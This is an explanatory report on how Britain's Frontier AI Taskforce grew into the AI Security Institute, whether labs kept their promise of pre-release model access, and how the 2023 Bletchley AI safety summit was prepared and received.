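Sunak announced in his 12 June speech that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The aim was to help build better evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. A tester might check, for example, whether a model gives useful help to someone planning a biological attack. Early access could let the tester do this before the model is released and an attacker can use it.

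The second reason Hogarth gave the Lords was that he did not want the public to depend on companies "marking their own homework" as the technology grew more powerful. OpenAI had published a document summarising its own safety tests when it released GPT-4, which he thought was an earnest effort.

The promise was loosely worded and not legally binding, and Sunak announced no deadline or penalty. "Early" access sounds like access before release, but a company could give "priority" access to a model that was already on sale. Tech Monitor reported that the commitment covered pre-release versions of any new model, which was more than Sunak had claimed. Sunak also did not say what would happen if the Taskforce found something alarming and the company wanted to release the model anyway.

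### From Taskforce to institute

By early September, seven weeks after Smith left, the government had renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce. The new name suited the purpose set out in June better than the one set out in April. According to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*, the Taskforce's first progress report described it as a "startup inside government". Yarin Gal, an Oxford academic, became research director. The director, Ollie Ilott, had run part of Sunak's private office, which gave the Taskforce a personal link to No 10 in addition to its formal one.

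The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser were also members. According to the progress report, the Taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of collective experience. That is an odd measure because it doesn't show what they had found, but the hiring was rapid for a government department that had started with one researcher.

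Sunak turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) reports that the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that Hogarth insisted its focus had been on security "from the start". His evidence to the Lords, which covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and working with the intelligence services, supports him. But his claim is true only from June 2023, when he started, because in April the government had barely connected the Taskforce with national security.

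In October 2026 Narayan said the institute had over a hundred technical experts. The government appointed Henry de Zoete as its director in August 2026. According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), he had played a key role in setting it up. Nate Burnikell joined at the same time as chief strategy officer, and the institute's website now describes both men as directors in its introduction to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, who helped build up the institute's research, gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September to become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In a list from February 2025, Hogarth's last term as chair runs until 9 December 2025, but the government may have extended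 it since.

### Did the labs keep their promise?

At first the record was mixed. The summit in November 2023 produced a further agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute. Computer Weekly reported that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concerns in May 2024 about press reports that the institute had been unable to test some models before release. According to the committee's statement on Wired-GOV, Clark wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models. Because the promise was voluntary, publicity was about the only sanction available.

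Access seems to have improved after that. In a written answer in April 2026, Narayan said the institute had tested over 30 models. The following month a minister told MPs that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking (Westminster Brief). "Engaged with" could mean less than full testing. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, so the promise had produced some practical benefit.

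Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations had received access and that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company as saying that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the American government to widen access. The American government had temporarily banned exports of an earlier Mythos model that summer, so Anthropic may have been trying to avoid trouble with its own government rather than to avoid British testers.

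Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report with Burnham in the Commons. According to the Press Association's account, in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also help keep the country safe. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release the previous week.

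Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "because they're American companies". The restriction lasted 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would keep its early access. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

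The institute still has no legal power to demand access to a model. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, Labour ministers had earlier planned to put it on a statutory footing, though mainly to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The committee also pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will report incidents, or act when they disagree with the government about a model's safety.

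A law would help if a company chose not to cooperate, since Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. It would help less if a foreign government blocked access. If the US government forbade Anthropic to hand over a model, a British law could keep that model off the British market, but the institute still could not test it.

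## The AI safety summit: how it was prepared and announced

Smith had less influence over the summit than over any other part of Britain's AI policy. Sunak decided to hold it, his advisers organised it, and by the time it met at Bletchley Park she had been out of government for more than three months. But she sat in on one of the preparatory meetings, and for six weeks she was one of the ministers who explained the summit to Parliament and outside audiences.

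### The fortnight before the announcement

On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), Smith "also joined the meeting", but the statement gives only the views of Sunak and the executives. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats" (threats to humanity's survival). They also discussed safety measures the companies might take voluntarily and how countries could work together. Sunak thought Britain was well placed to lead the international discussion, but the statement does not mention a summit.

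The Guardian called this No 10's first acknowledgement of an existential risk from AI. It may have been the first time No 10 used the phrase, but it had more or less acknowledged the idea in April. The head of GCHQ had briefed the cabinet on AI, and reporters asked afterwards whether the government had considered an existential threat to humanity. "We are well aware of the potential risks posed by artificial general intelligence," the Prime Minister's spokesman replied, according to the Jersey Evening Post, adding that Donelan's department was leading on the issue. He accepted the premise of the question without repeating its wording. DSIT had also mentioned existential risks in the white paper. In May the Prime Minister and the three companies put the phrase in a joint text for the first time, though they said only that they had discussed such threats, not how likely they thought them.

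Six days later, on 30 May, all three executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, among the signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Sunak shared the statement on Twitter and said the government was looking at it "very carefully". He told broadcasters that he wanted people to be reassured, and that Britain could take a leading role by working with other countries as well as companies, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

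Clifford then warned in a television interview that AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans" within two years, the Irish Times reported in *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). The IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns* records that he later said headlines of this kind did not reflect his views.

Some of the government's own advisers disliked the direction of the debate. Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and interim chair of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, wrote to Smith on 6 June to warn against "simplistic narratives around existential threats" (Lawrence, 2023). He still supported the white paper and thought ministers should concentrate on practical measures already under way, such as the Online Safety Bill.

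Smith almost certainly had not read the letter when she spoke in Paris that day, but her speech was closer to his view than to the extinction statement. She was opening a technology forum at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. In *Secretary of State opening speech at Global Forum for Technology*, Smith (2023) argued that technology was changing so fast that governments "can’t only rely on traditional governance models". She said they needed to be flexible and to work with businesses, academics and civil society, but she did not propose a new institution or rule. Eight days later, as Parallel Parliament records, she defended the white paper's reliance on existing regulators. The two positions are compatible, since she had said only that traditional models were not enough on their own, but she did not explain on either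 occasion what should be added to them.

She named several risks in Paris:

- virtual reality could become a breeding ground for hate
- algorithms could discriminate
- generative AI, trained mostly on data from rich countries, could be of less use to people in poor ones
- people could use synthetic biology to make new pathogens and bioweapons

She did not mention human extinction or people losing control of AI, but this is not very significant, because the speech covered technology in general, including virtual reality and engineering biology. She also did not mention the summit, which was Sunak's to announce. He did so the next day.

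### What Sunak announced on 7 June

The UK government published the press release *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* while Sunak was visiting Washington. The release describes him as meeting President Biden that day, but the government's *PM and President Biden of the USA meeting* (2023) dates the meeting to 8 June.

Sunak's government promised that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. "Key countries, leading tech companies and researchers" would agree measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks, including those from frontier systems. The government did not give a date, a venue or a list of countries. Its press release mentioned China only as one of the two countries ahead of Britain in AI. In Washington, Sunak planned to stress the importance of "likeminded allies", which suggested that he was not thinking of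 China. The government did not list charities or campaign groups among the participants, although Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, quoted in the same release, expected civil society to be there.

The release quotes five company representatives, including Hassabis, and one minister, Sunak. It mentions Smith once, by title, as the host of a roundtable with AI companies, and omits her from the passage on the 24 May meeting.

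After the meeting in Washington, Sunak said Biden backed his plan to convene "likeminded" countries, Dawn reported. The two governments also included the summit in the Atlantic Declaration, the economic agreement they signed that day, according to Akin's *UK Signs Atlantic Declaration* (2023).

### "Late in the game"

Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian MEP who was helping to steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, said Britain was "late in the game". The EU was well ahead on legislation and was already discussing a code of conduct for AI with the United States.

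Sunak had also indicated that he wanted Britain to host a future international AI regulator. On 12 June he told London Tech Week that he wanted to make the country "the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". Critics doubted that other countries would accept a regulator in London. The Week's *Rishi Sunak’s gambit* reports that he "bristled" when someone asked whether a "midsize country" was right for the job, and gives the cynical view that he was looking for a global role for Britain after Brexit. Sunak replied that a mid-sized country could be a trusted place for the work, according to TelecomTV's *UK prime minister Sunak stakes claim to AI fame*. The government also argued that Britain ranked third in the world in AI, had been among the first to publish a plan for regulating it, and could move faster outside the EU.

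These are decent arguments for hosting a meeting but much weaker ones for hosting a regulator, which would need power over the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, as is Google, which owns DeepMind. Sunak compared the summit with COP, the annual UN climate conference, but hosting COP does not make a country the home of climate regulation. Tudorache was right about legislation, but Britain was early in getting governments together to discuss the most capable models. The government did not mention an international regulator when it announced the details of the summit in August and September.

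### How Smith described it

On 14 June Smith told MPs that Britain should lead on AI internationally, "as the Prime Minister has set out", and would do so with "our global summit on AI safety". A week later she attended the last meeting of the AI Council, a group of outside experts who had advised the government since 2019. DSIT was replacing it with a looser pool of advisers. Lawrence attended as a member. According to the minutes of the AI Council (2023), the members thought Britain should try to influence AI technologies before companies released them, and Smith said the country had an opportunity to lead. The summit doesn't appear in the minutes, so the government seems to have made little use of its standing advisers in planning it, at least at this meeting.

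Smith gave her fullest account of the summit in a short video for an event at Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs. The transcript, Chatham House's *Global AI Governance*, is undated, but Ebrahimi (2023) reported on the event the same day, Wednesday 28 June, in *Governments and businesses must get to grips with AI, Tony Blair warns*. Smith said that the summit would bring together partners from across the world to consider the risks of AI, including frontier systems, and discuss how these could be "mitigated through internationally co-ordinated action". Most of this repeats the 7 June press release almost word for word. She left out the aim of agreeing safety measures, but this was probably not a change of policy, because Viscount Camrose had repeated that aim in a written answer a week earlier.

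Most of what she added was about the benefits. She argued that if governments dealt with the risks, they could use AI to find new drugs, support patients and cut carbon emissions. She did not mention extinction here either, and gave no hint about China. She ended by inviting the audience to join her and Donelan in the work.

Bronwen Maddox, the director of Chatham House, said that she could not question a video. She added that people in government knew they wanted to do something and had "three months to work out what". Tony Blair, who was on the panel, thought it "completely possible" for Britain to lead if it worked closely with the United States and the EU.

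### Who organised it, and what August added

Sunak pledged the summit in June 2023, according to a note in the government's August press release. In August, the government named the organisers, the venue and the date. PoliticsHome's *Former Tech Secretary Hopes AI Safety Summit Sparks "National Conversation" On Regulation*, from late October 2023, says Smith oversaw the "beginning stages of preparations", but it wrongly describes the summit as "announced in August", which would place the announcement after she left in July.

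| Date in 2023 | What the government made public |
|---|---|
| 7 June | Britain will host a summit in the autumn |
| 10 August | Clifford and Jonathan Black will lead the preparations |
| 24 August | The summit will meet at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November |
| 4 September | The summit has five objectives, and formal talks with countries and companies have begun |
| 26 October | China has accepted an invitation |

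Black had been a deputy national security adviser and had represented Britain in preparing G7 and G20 meetings. The UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations* announced him and Clifford as the Prime Minister's representatives, who would bring together countries, companies and experts. Two weeks later, the UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* confirmed Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, as the venue, which UKTN's *Bletchley Park to host UK’s AI safety summit in November* (2023) had already reported.

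Donelan set out the summit's objectives in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). The government wanted countries to agree on what risks frontier AI posed and how to continue working together. It also wanted to identify safety measures for individual organisations, find research that countries could share, and show what safe AI could do for people.

Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in November that the Prime Minister "decided to hold the summit, in the summer". The official biography of Henry de Zoete, the Prime Minister's adviser on AI in 2023 and 2024, credits him with leading the government's AI strategy, including the summit (the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*). How Clifford, Black and de Zoete divided the work is less clear. On the day the government named Clifford and Black, Akin's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) still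 listed who in government was in charge as an open question.

Smith's officials probably did some of the early work, and she may have shaped it in ways that were not publicly recorded. But No 10 made the decision, announced the summit and handled the later negotiations. The public learned very little about the plan while Smith was in office. On 21 June Camrose told peers that the government was "exploring how best to ensure representation" from academia and civil society. Five days after Smith left, Paul Scully answered a question from 17 July by saying that preparations were "still ongoing" (Hansard).

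### The guest list

The argument over China began the day after the announcement. No 10 had said only that it would invite "like-minded" countries. *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* (Devlin, 2023) quoted two Conservative committee chairs who wanted China included. Tobias Ellwood, of the defence committee, argued that the dangers of AI would not stop at borders, so rules needed everyone's support from the start. Alicia Kearns, of the foreign affairs committee, wanted Britain to understand China's abilities better and seek common standards. No 10 declined to comment, and there is no sign that Smith took a side in public.

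In late August it was still unclear whether China would attend, according to the BBC's *Bletchley Park to host AI safety talks in November*. The government invited it, and a week before the summit the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, confirmed that it had accepted, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). Liz Truss, the former prime minister, was "deeply disturbed" and argued in a letter that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control, according to City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*. Donelan answered that a serious conversation about AI had to include the country that was second in the field, as recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023).

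Clifford told the committee that China took part fully on the first day of the summit and in a meeting of ministers on the second. Sunak, whose original idea had been a meeting of allies, chaired a separate session that day for like-minded countries only, on testing companies' models. Clifford said the restriction was practical, because Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve customers in each other's markets and the testing required close cooperation on security.

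The summit also drew criticism in the UK. The Institute for Government noted criticism of a "narrow cast list" and a "doom-laden focus" on hypothetical risks. The creative industries were unhappy at being left out, and the SNP objected that the Scottish and Welsh governments had not taken part. Donelan said that a two-day meeting could not include everyone and that ministers had held roundtables with the creative industries beforehand.

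In the October interview, PoliticsHome asked Smith whether there should be more events with a wider range of voices. "Yes, I hope so," she said, but she added that the government need not organise them. She pointed to the AI Fringe, a series of independent events held during the same week, as a way to make the debate inclusive. This view was generous, because people at the Fringe could discuss the summit but not take part in it. A photograph in *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023) shows Smith speaking at the Fringe in conversation with the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt.

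Smith was more interested in what would happen to regulators afterwards. She wanted a "national conversation" about where Britain had the skills and resources to deal with AI, and said Parliament would want to help regulators "do that big job". This went a little further than her answers in the Commons, where she had mostly presented the regulators as ready to start. She still did not call for new legislation or quantify what the regulators needed, and she left the details to Donelan.

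### What Bletchley produced

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which set out a shared view of the risks of frontier AI and committed them to work together to understand those risks. The countries also agreed that Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science. South Korea and France agreed to host the next two summits.

The declaration was general, as Clifford admitted, because so many governments had to accept it. The agreement from Sunak's session was more specific. Nine leading developers would work with the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea to test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford thought this necessary because companies lacked the secret knowledge needed to test for some national security threats, and because competition would press them to release models sooner.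 OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and he doubted it could spend that long again.

This came closest to the safety measures the government had promised in June, but it was voluntary. Labour's Matt Rodda asked Donelan how she would bring in a new company with advanced models, or stop an existing one from leaving. She replied that a law would take about a year and the next models would arrive within six months. That was a good reason to start with a voluntary agreement, but not to delay work on a law.

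The summit did less to advance Sunak's hope of making Britain the home of AI safety regulation. On its first day the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced that the United States would set up its own safety institute, and Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech elsewhere on American policy. Anand Menon, who runs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that the Americans "definitely cut across the summit".

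Assessments depended largely on what people had expected. Clifford said that in the summer the organisers would probably have settled for getting AI safety onto the international agenda. By that standard the summit clearly succeeded. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* was also favourable. A year later the Labour MP Steve Race, quoted in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit blasted a ‘damp squib’ by Labour* (2024), complained at a party conference that the summit had no real "follow through". The testing agreement and the further summits are evidence against this, but he had a point about Britain's own laws, which had not changed.

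Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. France held the third in Paris in February 2025, and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. None of these three summits had "safety" in its title.
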